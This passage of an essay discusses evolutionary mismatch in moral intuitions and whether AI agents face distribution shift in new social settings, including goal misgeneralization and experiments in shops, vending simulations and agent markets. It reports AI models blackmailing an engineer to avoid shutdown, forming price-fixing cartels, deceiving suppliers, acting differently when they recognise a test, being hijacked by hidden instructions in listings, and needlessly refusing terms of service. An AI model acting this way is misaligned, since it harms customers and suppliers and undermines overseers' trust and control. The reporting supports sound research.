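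The psychology is also disputed. In *Brains, trains, and ethical claims*, Dale and Gawronski note that many cognitive scientists reject Greene's account of moral judgement as a contest between automatic emotion and controlled reasoning. Singer had relied partly on a finding that people who approved of close-up harm took longer to decide, as if they were overcoming an emotion. In 2009, Jonathan McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the data and traced that result to a few of the dilemmas.

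### Intuitions on both sides

Singer's case also starts from an intuition, that it would be wrong to leave the child in the pond. In *The Drowning Child and the Expanding Circle*, Singer (1997) reports that virtually all his students agree that distance and nationality make no moral difference, but they bring that judgement to the argument too. The urge to save a child in front of us is probably more likely to have evolved than this judgement. If an evolved origin were enough to discredit a response, we could treat the nearby child and the distant child consistently by ignoring both. Almost nobody accepts this, which suggests that the duty to the nearby child does not depend on where the urge came from.

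The belief that five deaths are worse than one could also be an evolved intuition. Singer answers that evolution does not explain this belief well, because natural selection gave people little concern for humanity as a whole. He calls it a rational intuition, like the philosopher Henry Sidgwick's axiom that, from the point of view of the universe, one person's good matters no more than anyone else's.

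This answer only partly succeeds. A band that lost five hunters was in more trouble than one that lost one, so a preference for fewer deaths among one's own people could easily have evolved. It is harder to explain this way why the preference should extend equally to strangers. But a belief is not true just because evolution fails to explain it. Most consequentialists also rely on the belief that pain is bad, which has an obvious evolutionary explanation. Singer concedes that separating judgements with a rational basis from the products of history is a large and difficult task, and says that the alternative is moral scepticism.

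### Retraining an intuition

The philosopher Peter Railton is more optimistic, arguing in 2014 that people keep adjusting their moral intuitions through experience, so these need not be crude reflexes. He imagined a defence lawyer who senses that her careful, detached style is alienating the jury, even though the evidence is on her side. She follows the feeling, speaks from the heart and wins. Her intuition is much more like a chess master's sense of a good move, which is learned through experience, than like an instinct that evolved in the Pleistocene.

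Greene (2017), in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, accepts much of this and now thinks that trolley judgements, too, come mainly from learning. He argues that learning produces good intuitions only if the learner's past cases represent the ones she will face later and the feedback rewards what she values. For example, fishing in the Caribbean may prepare someone to fish in the Mediterranean but not to ice fish in Manitoba.

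Even a well-trained habit may not adjust at the moment of decision. Researchers trained hungry rats to press a lever for food, then let them eat until they lost interest in it. Under some conditions, the rats kept pressing because they had attached a value to pressing the lever rather than to the food. People can similarly feel that an act is good or bad after the reason for that feeling has gone.

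Railton's optimism therefore applies less where feedback is poor. A nurse who treats patients every day can see whether her first impressions were right. Someone who donates online may get the same grateful email whether the money saved a life or paid for a warehouse nobody needed, so ten years of giving could leave the donor's intuitions no better. Railton warns that unrepresentative experience produces biased intuitions.

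### What makes an act right, and how to decide

People can follow Greene's advice to reason about some problems without calculating the consequences of everything they do. Philosophers distinguish a criterion of rightness, which states what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing what to do. A utilitarian may believe that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare, but still keep promises without calculating, because people who calculate tend to find excuses to break them. In *How Neuroscience Can Vindicate Moral Intuition*, Freiman similarly argues that psychology and neuroscience support intuition as a utilitarian's decision procedure for personal conduct.

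The philosopher R. M. Hare developed this into a two-level view. At the intuitive level, people follow simple rules without reconsidering them each time. At the critical level, they use utilitarian reasoning to choose those rules and settle conflicts between them. Rule consequentialism goes further and makes the rules part of the standard of right action. In Brad Hooker's version, an act is wrong if it breaks the rules that would have the best results if nearly everyone accepted them. When breaking a good rule would do slightly more good on one occasion, a rule consequentialist can say keeping it is still right. Hare would say breaking it is right, but a sensible person would usually keep it anyway.

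On both views, a rule depends on its results in particular conditions, so people should review it when the conditions change. Take the hospital purchasing officer who returns a salesman's favour with a contract. The figures below are invented, and show how often three ways of handling favours might lead to the wrong decision:

| Way of deciding | Wrong decisions per 100, among neighbours | Wrong decisions per 100, in the purchasing office |
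|---|---|---|
| Return every favour | 5 | 60 |
| Judge each case separately | 15 | 40 |
| Accept no favours | 50 | 5 |

Returning every favour is the best policy among neighbours but the worst in the hospital office. Judging each case separately is not much better there, because an officer who enjoys the favours will tend to find reasons for accepting them. The best replacement is another simple rule. Evidence of mismatch shows only that returning every favour works less well than it used to. To choose a replacement, the hospital also needs to know how the alternatives perform.

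### Calculation and the second best

Gigerenzer disputes the common view that people who can't calculate the best act should still come as close to it as possible. He uses an economic result called the theory of the second best. According to this theory, if an optimum requires several conditions at once and one of them can't be met, meeting more of the others may improve the result, worsen it or leave it unchanged.

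Suppose a factory with no competitors keeps its prices high and its output low, and its smoke harms the town. The best outcome would require both competition and a charge for the smoke. If the government can't impose the charge, opening the market to competitors meets one of these conditions but can still do harm. If output rises by 50 tonnes, and each extra tonne gains buyers and sellers £100 in total but causes £200 of damage, the net loss is £5,000.

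A donor can make the same kind of mistake when choosing between a clinic and a clean-water project. She can count the patients the clinic treats, but not the illnesses that clean water prevents. Counting the patients more precisely brings her closer to a full calculation, but it may also push her towards the clinic even if the water project does more good.

This weakens step 5 of the argument for distrust. When experience has not prepared our intuitions for a problem, we often also lack the probabilities that a calculation needs. The theorem shows only that resembling an ideal calculation does not guarantee a good result, not that a simple rule will do better. We have to test which method works better, as in the comparison of Markowitz's formula with an equal split.

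Gigerenzer also takes the theorem as a challenge to maximising as a moral ideal, which seems too strong. Anyone who says a simple rule led to a better outcome is already using some measure of outcomes, and a consequentialist can keep that measure as her criterion while following the rule.

Gigerenzer says that his account does not set moral goals, such as whether someone should become an organ donor, but can help people more efficiently reach goals they have already chosen. He points out that the Mafia also runs on moral principles, so the fact that a rule holds a group together does not show that the group's purpose is good.

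### Reviewing a rule

Finding a mismatch gives people a reason to re-examine a moral rule, but it doesn't show what should replace the rule, or even that the rule should change. The economist Friedrich Hayek regarded the demand that people receive what they deserve as a primitive instinct that endangered market societies. Someone who shares that sense of justice could accept his account of its origins and conclude that markets should change instead.

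A review of the rule of helping those nearby first would start with Singer's point that aid can now reach distant people. It would also have to consider whether people owe more to their families and fellow citizens, how much good particular charities do, and how demanding a rule can be before people ignore it. Suppose 1,000 people each earn £40,000. If ten of them follow a rule of giving away half, they raise £200,000, whereas 100 of them following a rule of giving a tenth would raise £400,000.

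Singer replies that people's idea of a reasonable gift depends heavily on what others around them give, so a demanding rule might become easier to follow as it spread. He adds that such figures are relevant to what we should require of others, not to what each of us ought to give. Giving What We Can, which his essay helped inspire, asks members to pledge 10 per cent of their income, and more than 11,000 people have done so.

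## Is an AI agent in a new social setting facing the same problem?

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks, such as answering email or buying supplies, with little supervision. Most agents now run on a language model, which learns from large amounts of text and then gets further training on how to behave. An agent may learn to be obliging in conversations with honest users, then have to deal with strangers, some of whom want to cheat it. Machine-learning researchers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the situations a system learned from and those it meets in use.

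### Polite requests

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses an act in each situation. Let p be the distribution of situations in training, and R(x, π(x)) the reward that policy π earns in situation x. Training looks for the policy with the highest average reward:

J_p(π) = the average of R(x, π(x)) over situations x drawn from p.

When the policy is in use, situations come from a different distribution, q, so J_q(π) is what matters. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) points out that the best policy under p is not guaranteed to be close to the best under q.

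Suppose an agent gains 1 by helping an honest person, loses 20 by helping an exploiter, and gets 0 by refusing. In training, 99 per cent of the people who ask politely are honest, so an agent that grants every polite request averages 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 20 = 0.79. If it then moves to a setting where 10 per cent of polite askers are exploiters, its average falls to 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1. The policy does better than refusing everyone only while fewer than 1 in 21 polite askers, or about 4.8 per cent, are exploiters.

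Training can even favour this policy over a safer one. Suppose the agent could check each request for a 0.2 reduction in reward, and the checks caught nine in ten exploiters without turning away anyone honest.

| Policy | Average with 1% exploiters | Average with 10% exploiters |
|---|---|---|
| Grant every polite request | 0.79 | −1.10 |
| Check first | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 |

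The check does 0.02 worse than the simpler rule in training, so an agent trained only for the best average would enter the new setting without it. This would not be a training failure, because the simpler rule fit the training environment better.

A good average can also hide dangerous behaviour in rare cases. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of self-driving cars that learn by imitating people. One model may score better than another because it predicts ordinary driving on wide roads more accurately, even though it is far worse at avoiding rare hazards. The paper proposes testing each requirement separately, with its own pass mark, so that success in routine cases can't make up for failure in rare ones. An agent that grants every polite request would fail any test in which all the requests came from exploiters, whatever its average score.

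### Which kind of shift is it?

Researchers classify shifts by what changes. If x is what the agent observes and y is the right response, the two main kinds are:

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How common each situation is, p(x) | The right response to each situation, p(y given x) |
| Concept shift | The right response to the same situation, p(y given x) | How common each situation is, p(x) |

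The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates covariate shift with a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do it with cartoons. What counts as a cat hasn't changed, but the program wasn't trained on pictures of this kind.

*Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) adds prior probability shift, in which the proportion of each type of case changes but each type looks the same as before. This describes the polite requests, because honest people and exploiters write just as they did in training, but there are more exploiters. For the agent, a polite message that used to carry a 1 per cent risk now carries a 10 per cent risk, so it should respond differently to the same words.

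How hard a new social setting is for an agent to handle depends on what the agent can see. Suppose colleagues are always honest, strangers are always risky, and the only change is that the new setting has more strangers. If the agent can tell colleagues from strangers, the change is a covariate shift, and an agent that learned to treat the two groups differently will cope. If it sees only their polite wording, it faces concept shift. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest kind, because no method can withstand arbitrary changes in what the evidence means. Giving an agent better information can therefore make the problem easier.

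A changed payoff is also a concept shift. For example, a shop's agent may recognise a refund request correctly, but the shop now pays for refunds that the manufacturer used to cover.

Changed scale fits these categories less well, because the agents' own acts change the environment. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple simulated world in which an agent earned rewards by chopping trees, and trees grew back faster when more were standing. While the agent was unskilled, chopping faster always earned it more reward. Once it became skilled, it usually cut down every tree and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to limit its chopping. Ostrom's herders faced a similar problem, although here a single agent was enough to cause it.

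### Keeping the skill but missing the goal

An AI system in a new setting can lose its skill, or it can stay skilled but pursue the wrong goal. Researchers call the second failure goal misgeneralisation, and it happens when a system learns to pursue something that matched the intended goal in training but differs from it elsewhere.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. In one, an agent learned to play a video game where it had to get past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, often missing it. In another game, the agent earned a reward only for opening chests, but keys were scarce in training. When there were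 more keys than chests, the agent still tended to collect every key before opening the remaining chests.

Shah and colleagues give an example closer to social life. Their agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it learned to do so by following a partner that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that took the worst possible route, the agent kept following and did far worse than if it had moved at random, although it could observe that it was losing points. When they instead turned its view upside down, it just got stuck. The bad partner did more harm than the upside-down view because the agent was still good at following.

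The researchers designed most of these cases to produce failure, so they show that goal misgeneralisation can happen but not how often it does. Language models can fail in the same way. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a model whose training questions all had A as the correct option. The model learned to choose an option by its position instead of its content.

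*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) showed that training examples alone may not determine which broader preferences a model learns. The researchers trained two copies of a model on the same examples, which expressed preferences among cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. Beforehand, one copy had read documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other had read documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

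A related failure occurred in Claude, Anthropic's language model. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. In fictional tests where the models acted as agents with access to tools, they sometimes took actions such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers think that chat had not taught the models how to behave as agents, so they fell back on patterns from the text they were first trained on, including science fiction about AI. If so, the failure came from a gap in training and is not a clear case of training rewarding a wrong goal.

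Training on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the transcripts also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. The company was testing its own model, but the results fit the cheese experiment. Many rules can produce the same good acts, and an explanation helps narrow down which rule is meant.

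### Is human evolution a fair comparison?

Writers on AI often compare this problem to human evolution. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) used the comparison to explain how training for one goal might produce a system that pursues another. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but it produced brains that pursue other goals, and some people decide not to have children. Similarly, a trained model might itself search for ways to achieve a goal, and that goal might match its designers' only in training. Hubinger and colleagues called the comparison "an evocative analogy" and did not expect it to survive close scrutiny.

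In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023) argues that the comparison is misleading. He says evolution shapes how people learn, while most of what they know and value comes from their own lives. AI training, by contrast, directly adjusts the numbers that store what a model has learned. Modern people also learned in the present rather than in the Pleistocene. Ancestral and modern people are therefore more like two systems with different training than one system in two settings, and we should expect two systems to differ more.

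Pope applies this to food in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to destroy humanity, had used the human taste for ice cream as an example of a preference that departs from what evolution selected for. Pope answers that people come to like ice cream because eating it activates the brain's reward system. He concludes that AI designers should avoid rewarding bad behaviour, which he admits isn't easy.

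A commenter on *My Objections* argued that the ancestral diet could not distinguish a taste for good food from a taste that also covers ice cream, because the two differ only once ice cream exists. Designers who teach by example have the same difficulty with situations they haven't foreseen. The coin experiment supports this argument without relying on evolution.

Others doubt that the example of evolution supports the worry. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that human intelligence has been an enormous success in evolutionary terms. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* suggests that, if the analogy holds, AI systems should mostly do what training selected them to do. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that explaining one event in human history is no reason to ignore evolution altogether.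 It argues that the same standard would rule out most arguments from past cases.

Pope seems right that we can't use evolution to estimate how often AI training will go wrong. But his argument, like the plasticity objection to human mismatch, does not apply to a villager who learns that people return favours and then moves to a city, because the villager is one learner in two settings. That villager is a better model for an AI agent than the human species is.

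### Where agents differ from people

Even the villager is an imperfect comparison, because designers choose what an agent learns from, whereas nobody planned his childhood to prepare him for the city. Designers can therefore reduce the problem when they can foresee the change. In the coin game, moving the coin in 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. But designers can easily overlook conditions that never varied in training. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to book restaurants for a woman's meetings with friends and keeps doing so during a pandemic. The side effects of training are also hard to predict. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) notes that researchers have repeatedly been surprised, for example when training models on a narrow kind of bad behaviour made them misbehave much more widely.

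Designers can also retrain an agent, which is far quicker than waiting for genes or customs to change. Retraining eases the problem once somebody has noticed it, but tests may miss it. Anthropic acknowledges that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Training on situations close to a test can make tests more likely to miss the problem. Kutasov and colleagues found that such training improved the test result without reducing misbehaviour on a separate set of checks.

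Retraining may also fix only the setting it covers. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a model with this limitation. Training it on tasks marked 2025 improved its performance on those tasks, but it still did badly on tasks marked 2026 and 2027. Training it on the 2026 tasks then did not help with the 2027 tasks. Because the researchers designed the model to fail this way, the result shows that such failures are possible, but not that they occur in ordinary models. A developer who always retrains on last year's frauds could still run into a similar problem.

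An agent's operator can simply tell it about its new setting. In the polite-request example, "one in ten people who write to you here is a fraud" would be enough for a capable agent to see that it should start checking. This may be the easiest remedy, but it works only if the agent correctly applies what it is told. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, an older language model, examples of sums with two unknown quantities, and told it to answer once it knew all the values. Asked for 6 + 2, it replied, "What's 6?" Current models follow instructions much better, but they can still misapply them. Li and colleagues found that a model trained on rules alone reinterpreted them to justify harmful acts in 20 per cent of cases, compared with 2 per cent when its training also explained the rules. Exploiters can also give an agent false information about its setting, so the agent must be able to judge whom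 to believe.

Identical copies make the problem worse because they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a trick has a 5 per cent chance of fooling an agent. Among 1,000 agents that err independently, each trick fools about 50. Among 1,000 exact copies, one trick in 20 fools all of them and the rest fool none. The average number fooled is the same, but an exploiter can try tricks on one copy until something works, which takes 20 attempts on average, and then use it on the other 999. Villagers have different experiences, so a story that fools one may not fool another. Real copies also vary somewhat, because they see different conversations and their answers are partly random. One advantage of copies is that a single repair can reach all of them at once.

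Finally, people adapt to how an agent behaves, which also worsens the problem because the agent's own generosity can cause the distribution shift. The share of exploiters in the example need not stay at 1 per cent if exploitation works. Suppose an agent hears from 99 honest people and one exploiter a day, and the number of exploiters doubles each month as word spreads. After three months there are eight exploiters a day, or 7.5 per cent of all askers, and the agent's average has fallen from 0.79 to −0.57.

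Pope accepts that some users will search for inputs that make a model misbehave, although he stresses that the training process is not an opponent. Human communities have swindlers too, but someone who tries a false story on one villager after another soon gets a bad reputation. An agent that keeps no record of past conversations can be told a thousand versions of the same story without detecting the pattern. Its operator could give every copy access to a shared list of known exploiters, which would spread warnings faster than village gossip. But, as on eBay, the list would do little to stop an exploiter who can return under a new name.

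## What has happened when AI agents were put into unfamiliar social settings?

Researchers first tested AI agents in games with unfamiliar partners. Since 2025, companies have also let language-model agents run shops and trade on people's behalf. Some agents seem to have failed because they followed a norm that suited their training, such as granting requests. Others lacked a skill, such as keeping track of what they had ordered. Either kind of failure can lose money, so a loss alone doesn't show which one occurred.

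### Games with unfamiliar partners

In self-play, an agent learns a game by playing with copies of itself. The copies can settle on conventions that no outsider knows. Carroll and colleagues, in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), tested such agents in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare soup together. The agents did very well with their own copies, but when paired with a program that imitated human play, they did significantly worse than agents that had trained with it. The pattern was weaker with real people.

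*OvercookedV2* (2025) describes agents that could perform every step of making soup. But when people put plates on several counters, the agents stood in corners or kept picking up and putting down the same onion.

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory and need each other's support. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), Bakhtin and colleagues studied a version without messages between players. An earlier agent, DORA, which had learned without any human games, was better than people at a two-player version, where there is nobody to cooperate with, but played the full game poorly with anyone except itself. Bakhtin and colleagues trained new agents with a penalty for straying far from human play. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, two of these agents had higher average scores than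 everyone else who played more than two games.

Google DeepMind made unfamiliar partners a standard test with Melting Pot. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced it with about 85 scenarios. Agents train in a simulated world, then interact with agents they haven't met in the same world. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains that the aim is to isolate the social change. If an agent does well with familiar partners and badly with strangers, ignorance of the physical surroundings can't be the reason.

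Training with varied partners helps an agent if those partners include the kinds of people it will meet. In a study with 25 people, *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) found that only an agent trained on deliberately different conventions scored higher than an expert human partner did. But *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent whose training partners cooked in different ways but all made onion soup, because it took fewer moves. When a person wanted to make tomato soup, the agent spoiled the plan.

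*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varied the kitchens as well as the partners. Agents trained in a single kitchen failed in 100 new kitchens. Agents trained with varied kitchens and partners did better than agents trained with varied kitchens alone.

### A shopkeeper trained as an assistant

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had not been trained for this job. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with employees through a workplace chat service.

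Employees soon talked Claudius into issuing discount codes, and it gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. It also offered all Anthropic employees 25 per cent off, although they made up about 99 per cent of its customers. Suppose an item costs the shop $8 and sells for $10. At full price, 100 sales earn a profit of $200. If 99 of those 100 buyers get the discount and pay $7.50, the shop loses $47.50 overall. When an employee questioned the policy, Claudius called the objection an excellent point and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

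Anthropic suspected that training as a helpful assistant had made the model too willing to grant requests. If so, the payoff from granting them had changed. Granting a harmless request in an ordinary chat pleases the user and usually harms nobody, but granting a discount in a shop takes money from the owner.

Other mistakes fit this explanation less well. Claudius told customers to send money to an account that did not exist, and quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what the cubes cost. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. An agent whose only fault was being too obliging should have accepted, since the sale would have pleased the customer and made a profit.

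One norm carried over well. Employees also asked for dangerous items and for instructions on making harmful substances, and Claudius refused.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving copies of the agent the same stock, tools and memory, and varying only whether customers plead for lower prices. If the agent priced goods sensibly until somebody pleaded, its willingness to please would be the cause. If it also sold at a loss to customers who never asked for lower prices, it would lack the skills to run a shop.

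Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. The company gave the agent customer records, a web browser and a display of what each item had cost. One of the most effective changes was requiring the agent to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared during this phase.

A second agent, "Seymour Cash", became the shop's manager. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items halved. But the manager approved about eight times as many requests for leniency as it refused, refunds tripled, and store credits doubled. The manager was a poor check on the first agent because, as Anthropic points out, both used the same underlying model and shared many of its weaknesses.

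The second phase gives some support to the idea of a misplaced norm, because the agent improved much more with honest customers than with people trying to trick it. One employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole section of the company had voted on a name for the manager. The agent believed this and soon announced that an employee named Mihir was the new chief executive. Better tools had helped it calculate prices but had not made it suspicious enough. But suspicion is partly a skill, since a shopkeeper has to recognise a lie before refusing to act on it.

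The model, tools and instructions all changed between the two phases, and Anthropic's employees had grown tired of asking for discounts, so comparing the phases can't show which change mattered most. When Anthropic let journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* try the system, the journalists talked it into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

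### Businesses that lost money for other reasons

An AI agent running a café in Stockholm did badly through lack of skill, without anyone pressing it for favours. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Andon Labs gave an agent based on Google's Gemini $21,000 to run the café and told it to make a profit and be friendly. In about its first month, the café took $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000 of its budget.

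The agent ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. On other days it failed to order bread in time. An Andon Labs employee suggested that records of old orders had dropped out of the text the model could process at one time. Giving the same model a reliable list of past orders would test this explanation.

In December 2026, Andon Labs published a trial in which three current models each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that all 15 lost money. The results in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* work out as follows:

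| Model | Total sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least money because it spent little. It also refused to accept websites' terms of service, which gets in the way of starting a company. This refusal may come from a cautious norm it learned as an assistant. But many new businesses run by people would also lose money in their first 77 hours, so the trial needs a human comparison.

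### From too trusting to ruthless

Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and operates a vending machine for a year. In some versions, several models compete at the same location. Their instructions are to do whatever it takes to maximise their bank balance.

In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 ended with an average of just over $8,000, and Futurism reports that it formed a price-fixing cartel when it competed with other models. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often and showed none of the other deceptive tactics of recent Claude models, but also earned much less. Opus 4.8 sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 had, and agreed to pay honest suppliers about twice as much.

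This looks like a trusting norm applied in a setting full of swindlers, but Opus 4.8 also made mistakes unrelated to trust, such as leaving its machine mostly empty and rewriting the same strategy document about 100 times per run. Its results improved considerably when Andon Labs reduced how much it reasoned before acting. The company thinks long reasoning had filled the model's working memory, so it had to summarise its records more often and lost details. Because the model and its training were the same in both conditions, the comparison suggests that poor memory caused a large part of the losses. Counting payments to swindlers separately in each condition would show whether memory also explains the misplaced trust.

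Later models were less gullible and more ruthless. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a cheaper rival quote and formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 averaged $11,182, then a record, while inventing supplier bids and ignoring complaints that warranted refunds.

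*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes a price agreement during the Opus 5 test. The competing models bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight.

Suppose three machines share 90 customers a day, all of whom choose the cheapest bottle. If all three keep the agreement, each earns 30 × $0.65 = $19.50 a day. A machine that undercuts the others by one cent earns 90 × $0.64 = $57.60 a day until they respond. In the simulation, Opus 5 matched the lower price, much as a tit-for-tat player would. GPT-5.6 Sol then complained to the simulated management and demanded a penalty for Opus 5. Management always replied that it might or might not act, but it never acted.

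Keeping the agreement would not have been good conduct either, because cooperation between the machines raises prices for their customers, just as favours between eBay raters misled later buyers. Teaching agents to cooperate more in general would therefore be a poor remedy.

By September, the worst behaviour had changed again. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no collusion among the three models, but all deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Opus 5.5 $9,235.

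In little more than a year, models from the same company went from giving away stock to cheating suppliers, which counts against any simple claim that training for helpfulness makes agents too generous. The later models did not fail at the goal in their instructions, so any fault lies in which norms they applied.

The agents may have applied the norms of a game, in the way that a poker player can bluff without being dishonest in the usual sense. Opus 4.8's written reasoning shows that it often recognised the simulation. It also considered whether the simulation would punish price-fixing, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had cited honesty when it refused to collude. A model that avoids cheating only because it might be penalised would probably cheat where nobody enforces the rules, but a model's written reasons may not be the real causes of its behaviour.

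Researchers could test whether these models would also deceive real suppliers by removing "whatever it takes" from the instructions and, separately, making the simulation harder to recognise. If the deception stopped in the first test, the instructions would be largely responsible. If it stopped only in the second, the models would seem to be treating the simulation as a game. If it continued in both, that would suggest the models are willing to cheat for profit.

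Dumey (2026), in *We let AI agents break the rules on Black Friday*, describes a simulation by his technology company in which most of the shopping agents followed the rules. One stole a television and another called the police.

### Markets where both sides are agents

Most websites and shops expect a person on at least one side of a sale. Microsoft researchers Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market without people. Agents representing customers looked for meals or building work, and agents representing businesses answered them. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer's benefit was

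utility = value × fit − price,

where fit was 1 if the order met every requirement and 0 otherwise.

Agents chose the first offer they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, and in most cases they almost never chose the third. Answering quickly gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, so a slow business with a better offer would have had little chance.

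Taking the first acceptable offer is a reasonable heuristic when looking further takes effort. Suppose prices are spread evenly between $10 and $20. The first offer will average $15 and the cheapest of three will average $12.50, so waiting for two more saves $2.50 on average. A hungry person might not make two more phone calls to save that much, but an agent can wait for two more messages with almost no effort.

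The habit could come from chat training, in which a model usually answers the message it has just received, or the models may be bad at comparing offers. When a search listed three identical businesses together, the leading models chose each about equally often, so they didn't simply prefer whichever was listed first. A better test would put the best offer third, once in a list and once in a series of messages. If an agent chose the best offer from the list but not from the series, it was able to compare offers but didn't wait to see them all.

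More choice also made results worse. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 4 per cent with GPT-4o. Bansal and colleagues think longer lists led agents to contact more unsuitable businesses, whose offers then arrived early.

Newer models had improved in some ways but not others. Some businesses made up awards or reviews, or hid instructions for the customer's agent in their descriptions. These instructions often diverted all of GPT-4o's payments to the dishonest business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost every trick, but in some conditions it still accepted the first offer every time.

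For a week in December 2025, agents in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) bought and sold real belongings for 69 employees, who could not intervene once trading began. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and participants generally rated the deals as fair.

The company also secretly ran versions of the market in which some people had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and others a weaker one, Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was only $12. The gap reflects a difference in skill, since both groups had the same task and the researchers assigned the models at random. People did not seem to notice, and gave the two models' deals almost identical fairness scores.

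Some participants told their agents to be friendly and others told them to bargain hard. After the researchers controlled for the higher prices that aggressive sellers had initially asked for, bargaining hard had no detectable effect. The agents could follow style instructions; one negotiated throughout as a down-on-his-luck cowboy. Telling an agent its role may therefore affect how it talks more than what it achieves.

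One agent explained a late reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects the agent was playing the part of a person chatting online. This is a fairly clear case of a habit from the training text being applied in the wrong setting, because the agent had no home and gained nothing by inventing one.

Behavior on social networks meant only for agents is harder to interpret. Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and soon claimed to have about 1.5 million of them. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people owned these accounts, and that people could post while posing as agents. A strange or hostile post there might reflect an agent's habits or its owner's instructions, or the owner might have written it.

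### Agents that share a lake

Piatti and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, gave five language-model agents a shared lake that could hold 100 tonnes of fish. Each month the agents caught as much as they chose, and then the remaining stock doubled, up to the limit. If each agent takes 10 tonnes, 50 remain and the lake fills up again. If each takes 12, the stock falls to 80 tonnes in the second month and 40 in the third, which is too little for each agent to take 12 again.

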